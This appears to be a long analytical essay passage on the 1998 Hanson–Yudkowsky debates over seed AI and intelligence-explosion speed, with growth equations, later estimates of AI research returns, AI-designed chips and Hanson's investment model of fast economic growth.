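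About an hour after Hanson's message, Yudkowsky answered that none of these cases had the right structure. He described evolution designing humans as A being optimized by B, and humans taking control of their own genes as A optimized by B optimized by A. A seed AI would be C optimized by C, and he expected its progress to look nothing like progress in the other cases. Hanson replied that cultures are as self-enhancing as anyone could ask, because they can choose to change what adults teach the young.

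They were both partly right. Culture has fed back on itself for thousands of years, but through brains whose basic design has hardly changed. A seed AI could also alter its equivalent of the brain. That difference is real, but we can't infer from it how big the effect would be. Hanson made this point later in the month, when he wrote that growth depends on many factors and does not suddenly explode just because a previously fixed one is allowed to grow.

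### Would the big ideas fit on one page?

Yudkowsky's picture of snaps and bottlenecks also depended on his view of the history of AI research as a few big wins in a "vast wasteland of useless failures". One of the wins was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb. It was the closest thing yet built to a seed AI, and Yudkowsky said he would have given it a 5% chance of setting off a singularity when Lenat ran it.

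Hanson wrote that if a half-dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, somebody could put them all on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good at AI programming as an expert. Nobody could write such a page, so he reasoned that experts must rely on many little insights that take years to pick up. He added that Lenat had drawn this lesson from EURISKO. Lenat concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and he moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer one small piece at a time.

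Yudkowsky, who wrote the page, first stated the central idea of general relativity in two sentences to show that an insight can be short and still take years to understand. He then summed up five AI programs and techniques in a sentence each. For neural networks, he wrote that a programmer can let many small, trainable elements catch a pattern instead of specifying it directly. For Cyc, he wrote that Lenat was wrong and that the project had met none of its major goals.

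Hanson's test is too strict, as the example of relativity shows. But students who spend years learning relativity spend most of that time absorbing smaller ideas in mathematics and physics, and Yudkowsky granted that science consists largely of small insights. By September 23 the two were closer to agreement. Hanson suggested that AI researchers had found the big ideas early and fewer since, except for ideas that needed faster computers. None of the big ideas had made AI programs ten times more productive on average. Yudkowsky agreed with this as a description of the past and present, but thought big wins were still to come. Hanson noted that young people who enter AI typically believe this about their own untested designs. Yudkowsky admitted that he fitted the stereotype and hoped to be an exception.

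Later events favored Yudkowsky on Cyc. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data, not programs whose common sense was typed in by hand. They do depend on a huge number of small pieces of knowledge, as Lenat thought any intelligent program would. Hanson's broader claim has lasted better. The basic method for building a modern language model fits on a page, but reading that page isn't enough to build a competitive one.

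### Does evolution make leaps?

Yudkowsky also drew evidence for sudden progress from evolution. Some biologists hold that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. He counted the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans, among these rapid changes. He argued that if breakthroughs and bottlenecks are normal where a mind cannot improve itself, they should be even sharper where it can.

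Hanson answered that these leaps were short only in comparison with a million years. He thought they changed the rate at which the human population could grow from then on, but did not increase the number of Cro-Magnons a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that population was the wrong thing to count. He argued that evolution had produced a jump in intelligence, which sped up the growth of culture and population, but that this intelligence could not increase itself further.

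This reply defends Yudkowsky's theory but weakens his evidence, because if human intelligence never fed back into itself, the Cro-Magnon example is not evidence of how fast such feedback would run. Yudkowsky also cited a press release about the biologist Orr's finding that evolution uses a few major mutations and many more minor ones. Hanson obtained the paper and reported that Orr had simply assumed that the environment changes suddenly and then stays the same. A species in Orr's model makes big moves toward its new optimum at first, and smaller ones as it gets close. If anything, this resembles Hanson's claim that easy gains come first.

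On September 17 Hanson tried to settle which comparisons they could use. He listed ten, including economic growth, animal learning, the growth of cities, scientific progress and specific programs that learn, and asked Yudkowsky which he would accept. "None, of course," Yudkowsky answered. He called reasoning by analogy worthless as an argument for or against a singularity. His own conclusions came from thinking through the design of a seed AI, and he wrote that people could reach the valid reasons for them only through technical knowledge.

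Hanson said his technical background was good enough to follow any reasons Yudkowsky could offer. He asked what "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" meant in numbers, and what it meant for a machine to have a billion times human power, given that computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn.

Yudkowsky had good reason to distrust the comparisons, because none of them involved a mind redesigning its own machinery. But nobody had built such a mind, so there was no data on one, and he had been using evolution and the history of AI as evidence since September 8. Without any comparisons, he had only his own expectation of how his program would behave. Hanson's comparisons can't prove that a seed AI would improve slowly, but they show that feedback is common and explosions are rare, so the burden of proof is on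 whoever predicts an explosion.

### The quarrel becomes mathematical

The formal discussion of Vinge's essay had ended on September 19, but Hanson and Yudkowsky kept going. On September 24 Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, complained that positive feedback was nothing new and that people had been redesigning AI programs for a long time, so neither fact suggested a break with history. When Yudkowsky restated his three quantities, with "optimization" in place of efficiency, Hanson translated them into equations. If P is power, O is optimization and I is intelligence, then an AI that works only on its intelligence improves it at the rate

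dI/dt = C(P, O, I)

where C is some function nobody knows. Two similar functions describe its progress when it works on its power or its optimization.

Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the translation and claimed that for any reasonable function the result is "either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either peter out or each lead to another. This is mathematically wrong, because if C is proportional to I, intelligence grows exponentially, which is neither flat nor explosive. Hanson gave the general rule the following day. Growth is slower than exponential if C bends downward as I increases (is concave) and faster than exponential if C bends upward (is convex), though in the convex case it "may still be very slow for a long time". He asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic than the alternatives, a question that later writers who model takeoff still have to answer.

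Yudkowsky had suggested one such function, in which technology x improves at the rate dx/dt = e^x and reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson objected that he had given no reason for this choice, and that even if it were right the growth might take centuries. We can see why by putting in two constants:

dx/dt = a·e^(bx), which starts from x = 0 and becomes infinite at t = 1/(ab)

If a is 0.01 per year and b is 1, x takes about 63 years to rise from 0 to 1 and becomes infinite in year 100. The curve is explosive, but most people alive at the start would die before then.

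Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect a sudden change. Computers and human brains work at very different speeds, and a program's improvements could take anything from a fraction of a second to millennia, so it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if they came at the pace of human research. This is a better argument than the claim about functions, because it doesn't require any particular C. But it applies only to an AI working alone. As long as people choose the experiments, check the results and decide what to try next, they keep the process near human speed, so that pace would not be a coincidence. Yudkowsky noticed that human programmers might be unable to work on things that happened on any other timescale.

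Hanson then offered a simple model of how an AI might improve itself. The AI has a list of ideas, each of which either fails or makes it 10% better. As it improves, it can test and carry out any one idea more quickly. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it goes through more failures to find each new success, and the successes take more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems get harder.

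Yudkowsky was delighted and said this was the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. Hanson pointed out that he had already made it in his first comment on Vinge. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI of fixed intelligence would use up its list in this way. But he thought human science advanced steadily because it had a mixture of people, including an occasional genius who broke a bottleneck. He asked Hanson to imagine that all physicists had the same mind. They would get nowhere with gravity until they all became Newtons, and then no further until they all became Einsteins. He thought an AI would progress like that, and would be clever enough at each new level to write a new list. He compared it to a climber whose arms grow longer with every rung of a ladder. A climber who can reach the next rung will probably be able to reach the one after that too, but will otherwise hang there until a human gives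 a push.

Hanson granted that a smarter AI would write new lists, but replied that scientists, firms and whole economies do too, and that their growth has rarely become faster than exponential as a result. By then he felt they were "going in circles". They agreed on the two forces but had no measurement of which was stronger.

### A modern formula

Economists who study research have a compact way to write this down. Nobody used it in the 1998 exchange, but it covers most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Let A be the ability of AI systems and E the research effort that goes into improving them. The percentage rate at which A grows is

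(1/A)·dA/dt = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as people use up the easier improvements. Hanson's list of ideas is an argument that β is large.

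If the machines do the research themselves, more able machines mean more research effort, and in the simplest case E equals A. The formula becomes

(1/A)·dA/dt = c·A^(λ−β)

The shape of the curve now depends on whether λ − β, the returns to research, is above or below zero. (It equals Sandberg's φ minus 1, so zero corresponds to φ = 1.) At +0.3, each doubling of ability takes 0.81 times as long as the one before, because 2^(−0.3) is 0.81. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times the length of the first. At −0.3, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, so growth continues forever but keeps slowing.

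| λ − β | If the first doubling takes a year, 1,000 times better after | A million times better after |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.3 | 30 years | 273 years |

Hanson expected an isolated AI's growth rate to stay constant or fall as it improved. He suspected that growth rates rise somewhat with the size of the world economy, but he thought this had been happening for millennia and was no reason to expect a sudden change. Sullivan expected exponential growth, with a constant growth rate. Yudkowsky did not expect a single pattern to hold throughout. He thought his seed AI's growth would accelerate sharply during a snap and slow sharply at a bottleneck. Max More thought each step up would make the next one easier, which implies accelerating growth, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how long the first step would take.

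More's position shows that the sign of λ − β alone doesn't determine whether a takeoff is hard or soft. If the first doubling takes a month and λ − β is −0.3, machines become a thousand times more able in two and a half years, even though progress slows throughout. If the first doubling takes twenty years and λ − β is +0.3, the same gain takes 93 years.

After debating Hanson again on a blog in 2008, Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. He matched three views of AI to values of k well below 1, just above 1 and well above 1, and assigned the middle one roughly to Hanson. The first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every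 two minutes. With the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small fraction of them had not come out after a delay. Delays in AI research matter in the same way, and no estimate of λ − β includes them.

By then Yudkowsky had also accepted something like Hanson's 1998 demand. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns on investment so that others could check it against history. He still thought human history was a poor guide to the answer, because people had never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains.

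### Measurements of AI research

Researchers can now estimate λ and β from data on AI itself. If ability has grown at a steady rate while people put more and more effort into research, the extra effort must have been just enough to make up for the problems getting harder. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of ability divided by the growth rate of effort. If ability has grown faster than effort, λ is larger than β, and progress would speed up once machines took over the research.

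*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, applies this test to AI software with the amount of hardware held fixed. It starts from an estimate by Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of five to fourteen months. Forethought combined this with a less careful estimate of efficiency gains in running models, and settled on a doubling of software efficiency about every six months. It concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of human researchers, which it used to measure research effort. If so, λ − β is above zero, and software alone could bring dramatically more advanced AI within months of machines becoming able to do all the research.

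This is the best evidence so far on Yudkowsky's side of the 1998 argument, but it depends heavily on what counts as effort. If efficiency doubles every six months, the number of researchers doubles every year, and λ is 0.6, then β is 0.3 and λ − β is +0.3. But AI researchers also use far more computing power for their experiments than they used to. If researchers and computing power together doubled every four months, the same record of progress would give a β of 0.9, and λ − β would be −0.3. These growth rates for effort are hypothetical, but the sign can change even if the data on software stay the same.

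Forethought treats the shortage of computing power and the months it can take to train each new model as serious obstacles. It argues that neither need stop the process, because better software would let experiments and training runs use less computing power and finish sooner. It also expects automated researchers to outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after full automation. This increase in research effort alone could matter more than the sign of λ − β. If effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, progress would become about 32 times faster, cutting a doubling time of eight months to about eight days. Even if λ − β were −0.3, ability would then increase a thousandfold in roughly eight months, unless a shortage of computing power got in the way. The fast side of the old dispute could therefore be right about the speed even if Hanson was right about the returns. Forethought's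 large population of cooperating machines is also closer to Hanson's picture of social growth than to a lone seed AI rewriting itself.

Other figures that Forethought collected fit neither man's view very well. They cover several decades of algorithms of all kinds, not only those used in AI. Forethought reports that nearly half the families saw basically no gain in efficiency on large problems, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in under a year on average. Those flat and steep cases fit Yudkowsky's view, but another quarter doubled every one to three years, a middle range he had thought would be a remarkable coincidence. Human researchers made these improvements, though, so the figures do not show how an AI working alone would progress.

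Forethought notes that AI companies already use AI systems for parts of their research, such as writing code and analyzing research papers. This is movement from A optimized by B toward C optimized by C, but the share of the work that machines do doesn't measure how fast the research goes. If an AI system did a quarter of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at the same speed as before, the whole job would go only about a third faster. The share also doesn't show whether the problems are getting harder, so it can't give a value for λ − β.

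A sudden speedup would be hard to interpret too. If AI software started improving four times as fast, the cause could be one very good idea, better data, or a large increase in research effort, whether human or machine. With λ at 0.5, a 16-fold increase in effort would produce the speedup at first, whatever the value of β. A better sign would be a pace that keeps rising even when nobody adds more people or computers, as it should if λ − β is above zero and machines are doing the research.

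## What happens when computers do the research on computers?

Yudkowsky published a simpler argument for an explosion in *Staring into the Singularity*, two years before he and Hanson debated seed AI. The argument requires only that computers think as well as people do and then work on making computers faster. It does not require a program that can redesign its own mind. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay to the list in *Sites* on November 18, 1996, and recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth". He described it as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. He also offered readers an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

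The argument starts from the regular doubling of computer performance, which Yudkowsky put at every two years. People do the research behind each doubling, and people don't get any faster. At that rate, he expected computers to match human thinking around 2035. Suppose computers then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, as before. But the researchers now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

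2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In a projection that Yudkowsky called fairly pessimistic, computing power would become infinite around 2039, and the twentieth doubling would take about two minutes. He considered it pessimistic because the machines became faster but didn't think any better.

The total is four years only because the machines wait for each doubling to finish before they use it. If they put every small gain to use at once, their speed V, as a multiple of the human level, grows at the rate

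dV/dt = (ln 2 / 2)·V²

and becomes infinite after 2.9 years.

The sum is correct, but it depends on some large assumptions. Each doubling must take the same amount of thinking as the last, however far the technology has come, and a computer that is twice as fast must get twice as much research done. There must be no physical limit on chip speed, and factories and experiments must speed up along with the researchers. The computers must also do all the work. If people still did a tenth of it at their old speed, no doubling could take less than about ten weeks.

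Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out a version in which people keep working while machines gradually overtake them. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by a fixed factor, and that people and computers both add to knowledge:

V = e^W and dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is the steady contribution from people. While V is tiny, the equations give an ordinary Moore's law, but later they give infinite speed at a finite date. If we scale them so that people working alone would double computer speed every two years, somebody watching the curve would have little warning. Ten years before the infinity, machines contribute only 3% as much as people do, and chips improve 3% faster than usual. Chips improve a third faster than usual four years before, and twice as fast as usual two years before.

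Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. To his surprise, much weaker assumptions still produced the infinity. It appeared even when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when the two were proportional.

When Finney brought these equations to the list in November 1999, he doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Hanson had a broader complaint, that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economics. Anyone can write down equations with or without an infinity in them, he argued, and the best guide is which ones have fitted past growth. He suggested a form in which several factors F, such as technology, population and physical capital,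 together determine how fast output Y grows:

dY/dt = F₁^a₁ · F₂^a₂ · F₃^a₃ · …

Each exponent is below 1, so increasing one factor alone brings diminishing returns. With three factors, each with an exponent of 0.4, ten times as much of one factor makes dY/dt 2.5 times as large, but ten times as much of all three makes it 16 times as large. Hanson's question about computers was whether they would change enough of the economy to tip it from decreasing to increasing returns overall.

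### Do faster processors mean faster progress?

Vinge made a milder claim, that minds that ran simulations faster would make faster progress and would create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". In September 1998, Hanson reduced this to a link between progress and processor speed and saw two immediate problems. First, growth had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Second, processors had become enormously faster over the last century, but the growth rate had hardly changed. Even someone who accepted the link would have to say how strong it was.

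In his comment on Vinge's essay, Hanson had also argued that a faster clock lowers the cost of some kinds of production just once, so world output jumps and then grows at its old rate. This is right for machines that produce goods. But if every researcher thinks ten times faster and nothing else holds them up, discoveries come ten times as often for as long as the problems stay equally hard.

Finney (1998) answered that computers might have been too small a part of the world's thinking to make a difference yet. He proposed adding all human brainpower and all computer power together. Suppose computer power starts at a thousandth of human brainpower and doubles every two years, while human brainpower stays fixed. The combined total rises by 3% in the first decade, roughly doubles in the second, and grows 17-fold in the third and 31-fold in the fourth. Before that growth, computers would improve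 for decades with almost no visible effect, as Hanson had observed. Finney thought that if computers also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might plausibly grow thousands, then millions, then billions of times.

Hanson allowed that this might be a plausible way to think about growth. But assuming total computing power kept growing at its present rate even after it dominated the economy, he estimated a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. It would mean growth of 41% a year and a thousandfold increase in two decades, which is a soft takeoff. The estimate assumes that Moore's law continues at the same pace after computers take over the research, and Yudkowsky used his calculation to argue that it wouldn't.

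Chislenko distrusted this way of forecasting. In his comment, he wrote that people always extrapolate whichever quantity is about to peak. They had extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and each had slowed down or failed to take off. Now they were extrapolating computer memory and speed. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge agreed that people do this, but thought hardware deserved special attention because powerful computers could plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument does give a reason for the curve to steepen, but population growth also had a feedback loop, and it slowed even though more people have more children.

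### More engineers, same doubling time

On September 18, 1998, Hanson quoted the passage from *Staring into the Singularity* and asked whose computing power was supposed to shorten the doubling time. If it was all of humanity's, the human population had grown for a very long time without any improvement in computer hardware, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time. If it was only the power devoted to hardware research, the number of people in that field had risen for half a century without a proportional drop in doubling times. He asked whether anyone had figures on this. He also doubted that having twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that a large number of them could have advanced computing much in 1700.

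Yudkowsky answered within three hours and gave up the scenario as a forecast. He wrote that nobody could justify assuming an endless series of equal doublings or AIs with exactly human abilities. He kept the general lesson that once AIs can affect the speed of research, the history of human research is no longer a guide to that speed. Asked in effect why he believed in the singularity, he wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He said that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project behind him, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. This was a step backward for the debate, because anyone could check the arithmetic of the doubling scenario but not his claim about what he could build. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

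The same day, Sullivan objected to Yudkowsky's phrase "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used each chip to lay out and simulate the next one, and he doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors. He also thought it misleading to compare all human thought with all computing, because most human intelligence goes into seeing, talking and dealing with office politics. He found it more interesting to compare the thinking an Intel engineer can devote to a design with the power of the chip on the engineer's desk.

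In Sullivan's crude model, a mind thinks up possibilities, evaluates them and remembers them. Paper had taken over much of the remembering and computers much of the evaluating, but people were still thinking up the possibilities. Computers would presumably take that over next, but he saw no reason why the result should be explosive, "as opposed to exponential".

People may set the pace of research only while they supply the ideas. Once computers do that too, none of the thinking happens at human speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998. He said he couldn't answer, but thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall all the way back to its 1998 level, which fits the idea that the engineers were setting the pace.

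Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) gave a good answer to Hanson's request for figures in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. So Hanson was right that a much larger research force had not shortened the doubling time.

The same figures do surprisingly little damage to Yudkowsky's sum, however. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that period, and 1.15 multiplied by itself 21 times is roughly 18. Each doubling therefore took about 15% more effort than the one before. If machines did the research, their effort would double with every doubling of chip performance, which far outweighs a 15% rise in difficulty. Each interval would be 1.15/2, or about 0.57, times as long as the last:

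2 × (1 + 0.57 + 0.57² + …) ≈ 4.7 years

This adds only about eight months to Yudkowsky's total. The intervals would shrink unless each doubling took twice the effort of the last. In that case, the research force would have had to grow two-million-fold over those 21 doublings to keep Moore's law going, but it grew 18-fold. Sullivan's point about chips that help to design chips doesn't change the result. Engineers had better computers with each generation, so the 15% already reflects that help, and machine researchers would get the same help.

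The calculation assumes that twice the effort brings twice the progress. Suppose instead that researchers duplicate so much of one another's work that it takes four times the effort to double the pace. Then the 18-fold increase in researchers produced only about a fourfold increase in useful work, and the problems were getting harder by about 7% per doubling. Doubling machine effort would increase useful work by 41%, so the intervals would still shrink, each to 0.76 times the last, and would add up to 8.2 years. But the intervals could stop shrinking if machines waste far more effort than people do, perhaps because they are copies of one mind and all have the same ideas. This would happen if doubling human effort doubles progress but doubling machine effort increases it by less than 15%.

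Factories also have to speed up. If making the chips takes six months of each two-year cycle and nobody can shorten that step, the cycles shrink toward six months and growth ends up exponential.

| Once machines do the research | Computers 1,000 times faster after | A million times faster after |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes the same effort, as in the 1996 essay | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Each doubling takes 15% more effort | 4.7 years | 4.7 years |
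| It takes four times the effort to double the pace | 7.7 years | 8.2 years |
| 15% more effort, and six months in the factory each time | 8.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Four times the effort to double the pace, and six months in the factory | 10.8 years | 16.2 years |
| Twice the machine effort gets only 15% more done | 20 years | 40 years |

The last row is the old Moore's law. Only the first three rows reach infinity, but the two with a factory delay still bring a thousandfold gain in about half the usual time. The 15% comes from decades in which engineers could keep making transistors smaller, and it could rise steeply as they approach the limit of how small transistors can get.

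### Murphy's Counterpoint

Under Murphy's Counterpoint, Vinge's half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, faster computers would not bring proportionally better research. Each doubling of hardware power would make software more effective by a smaller percentage than the one before. Starting from a machine of power 1, the eighth doubling adds a seventh, or about 14%. This is below the 15% needed to keep chip progress from slowing, and later doublings add even less.

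Vinge had made up this law by imagining an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously never been possible. The analyst would cite the Y2K problem, the fear that older software would fail when the year 2000 arrived, as the first famous case of large systems being "nibbled to death by rats". Bigger failures would follow whenever people tried to build something more complex.

Taken literally, the law can't hold once a human-level program exists, because two computers running copies of it can do roughly the work of two people, at least on problems they can divide between them. The law is more plausible as a limit on how good a single system can get. Vinge used it this way, since in his scenario nobody ever builds a human-level machine. It is a reason to think Yudkowsky's series might never start, but a much weaker basis for estimating how long the doublings would take if it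 did.

Whether Vinge's law holds in computer chess depends on how progress is measured. CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, published a graph on its blog showing that the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above another is expected to win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. A linear rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

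### Computers that design chips

Chip design gives some evidence of how much of this research machines can do. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* quotes Sunil Shenoy, a former head of engineering at Intel, who recalled that a chip needed only one or two engineers forty years ago. Projects later took huge teams years of work even though design software kept improving, much as Bloom and colleagues found.

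In August 2026, two people at the startup Architect Labs wrote the specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and the company's AI system designed and verified it in under two weeks. Redwood currently runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Based on measurements from the FPGA, the company projects that a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometer process would do 1.75 times as much work as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano on about half the power.

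Larger projects are speeding up too. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the usual chip design cycle from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to design their Jalapeño chip and send the finished design to the factory.

A shorter design cycle shortens the doubling time only if each new design is still much better than the last. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that AI agents designed a processor called Frostbite that got 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple type of processor, in tests before manufacture. On the 15 test programs that the agents had not used for tuning, the figure was 3.83. That is nearly two doublings, but over a simple design rather than the best chips available. People also still chose the goal. According to TechSpot's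 *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), humans picked the 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them.

Redwood has already completed a small version of Yudkowsky's loop. According to Wallstreetcn, AI models running on the chip found improvements to its timing and low-level software. When the architects change the specification, the system can rebuild, recheck and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours, except for whole-chip runs that have to wait for the design software to finish. Faster computers would shorten that wait, but wouldn't by themselves shorten the time a factory takes to make a new chip. Redwood can skip that step as long as it runs on an FPGA.

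## Hanson's investment model of fast growth

In the spring of 1998, Hanson asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. Computing power was doubling about every two years, while consumption per person was taking about 35 years to double. Even if chips doubled in speed every few months, the supply of food, housing and medical care might keep growing at its old pace.

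On February 27 Hanson urged the list to start from economists' standard growth models, as he would again in 1999, and wished that some other Extropian would learn the field before he did. Less than three weeks later he posted his own argument, *Why growth may stay slow* (Hanson, 1998), which suggested that better technology might hardly affect the growth rate for a long time. In June he published the full version, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), in the new *Journal of Transhumanism*. It treats explosive growth as a matter of supply and demand for investment.

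### The worst project anyone funds

In this model, capital is anything that helps make what people want, such as a factory, a road or a musician's skill. People can use it to make things to consume now or to make more capital. A project's rate of return is how fast it makes more capital. At 5% a year, 100 units of capital become 105 after one year.

Technology determines which projects are possible. Ranking them from best to worst gives a demand curve for capital that slopes downward, because the more people invest, the worse the last project they fund. Savers supply the capital, and they save a larger share of what they have only if the return is higher, so the supply curve slopes upward. The two curves cross at the worst project that still gets funded, and the return on that project is the market return.

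Hanson's supply curve is nearly flat over a long range, then turns up steeply as savings approach a ceiling. On the flat part, people save much more when the return rises slightly, so better technology mainly raises savings and barely changes the return. On the steep part, people already save almost as much as they ever will, so better technology raises the return, and growth can become very fast. Hanson placed the world of 1998 on the flat part and thought it might be partway through the bend toward the steep part in roughly a century.

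Hanson argued that investors would use up the extra return that the best projects earn over the worst one in a race to be first, so even a technology that produced some spectacular projects would not speed up growth on the flat part. For example, a project might return 5% if somebody started it next year but 20% if everyone waited ten years for the technology to improve. Because nobody could reserve the project while waiting, some team would start next year, as soon as it paid the ordinary return, and nobody would earn the 20%. Similarly, Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it very attractive investments, but several firms had earlier competed for that position, and they had tried harder because the prize was so large.

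If this is right, a technology could make a moderate number of projects much better without changing the growth rate. To raise the rate, it has to improve the worst project anyone funds, so it must be useful almost everywhere. The paper's companion argument is that slow inputs become bottlenecks, which would make such a technology even harder to find.

Hanson probably overstated how much value a race destroys. Competitors who start early also produce something early, and others can learn from their failures. He allowed for lasting property rights in a technical note, but only as an adjustment to one of his parameters.

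### Three equations

The supply of capital depends on how people compare the present with the future:

r = p + a·g

Here r is the market return after inflation, and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The discount rate, p, measures how much less people care about consumption a year from now just because it is later. Hanson set it at 3%, which halves the value of something about 23 years away. Risk aversion, a, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Hanson used a = 1, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich.

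With these values, people who expect to be 2% richer next year want a return of 5%. People who expect to be 40% richer want 43%, because they have little reason to save for a future in which they will have plenty.

The second equation divides up the return:

r = i·A

A is the total return, including benefits to outsiders, on the worst project that people fund, and i is the fraction of that return that goes to the investor. If a firm's invention earns it 5% and competitors who copy the idea gain another 5%, then A is 10% and i is 0.5. If i is above 1, the investment harms other people on balance.

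The last equation is bookkeeping:

g + n = s·A

Population grows at rate n, so the left side is the growth of total consumption. The savings fraction s is the share of all capital that people use to make more capital. It is much larger than the share of income that households put in the bank, because it includes education, training and research.

To combine the equations, set the two expressions for r equal, which gives i·A = p + a·g. Then replace g with s·A − n and collect the terms in A:

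A = (p − a·n)/(i − a·s)

Since g = s·A − n, it follows that

g = (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s)

Both quantities grow without limit as s approaches i/a, because the denominator approaches zero. That is the ceiling where the supply curve turns up.

Hanson's paper misstates g as s·(p − n)/(i − a·s). When a is 1, this equals s·A, which is total growth, g + n, rather than the growth per person he meant. With his 1995 figures (p = 3%, n = 1.4%, i = 0.5 and s = 0.34), the printed formula gives 3.4%. The corrected one gives 2%, which matches the per-person growth rate in his table. The 1.4% difference is population growth. The paper also states a condition as p < a·n that should be p > a·n. Neither error affects his conclusion, because both versions of the formula become infinite at the same value of s.

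### What 40% growth would take

If consumption per person grew at 40% a year and population at 1.4%, total consumption would grow by 41.4% a year and double every two years, as computing power did. Savers would then want a market return of 43%. If they received half the benefits, the total return would have to be 86%, and the savings fraction would be 41.4/86, or about 0.48.

A savings fraction of 0.48 is only 14 points above the 1995 fraction of 0.34, but the return on investment would have to rise much more. The worst project worth funding returned 5% to its investor in 1995, and it would have to return 43% for fast growth.

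The table shows the path between these two cases. The last column assumes that savings keep rising at the rate Hanson inferred from history.

| Savings fraction s | Total return A | Market return r | Growth per person g | Consumption per person doubles in | Year on Hanson's trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 35 years | 1995 |
| 0.40 | 16% | 8% | 5% | 14 years | 2055 |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 13% | 5.7 years | 2105 |
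| 0.48 | 80% | 40% | 37% | 2.2 years | 2135 |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 77% | 1.2 years | 2145 |

Hanson defined a singularity as growth per person far above the 3% discount rate, and he drew three conditions for it from the model. Investments must on balance benefit people who did not make them, the savings fraction must be very close to i, and the worst project funded must have a very large return.

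The condition about benefits to outsiders follows from what savers demand. If investors kept the whole return, then i would be 1 and A would be 43%, and the economy could grow at 41.4% only if people put 96% of their capital into making more capital. If half the return goes to others, 48% is enough. The condition about savings is met without intervention, because in the model people save more as returns rise, which brings s close to i. The remaining condition is a technology good enough to raise returns everywhere.

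### The year 2150

Hanson estimated growth rates for four dates and inferred the savings behavior that would explain them. The useful measure is s/i, which equals (g + n)/r and so does not depend on his guess for i.

| Year | Growth per person | Population growth | Market return | s/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
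| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |

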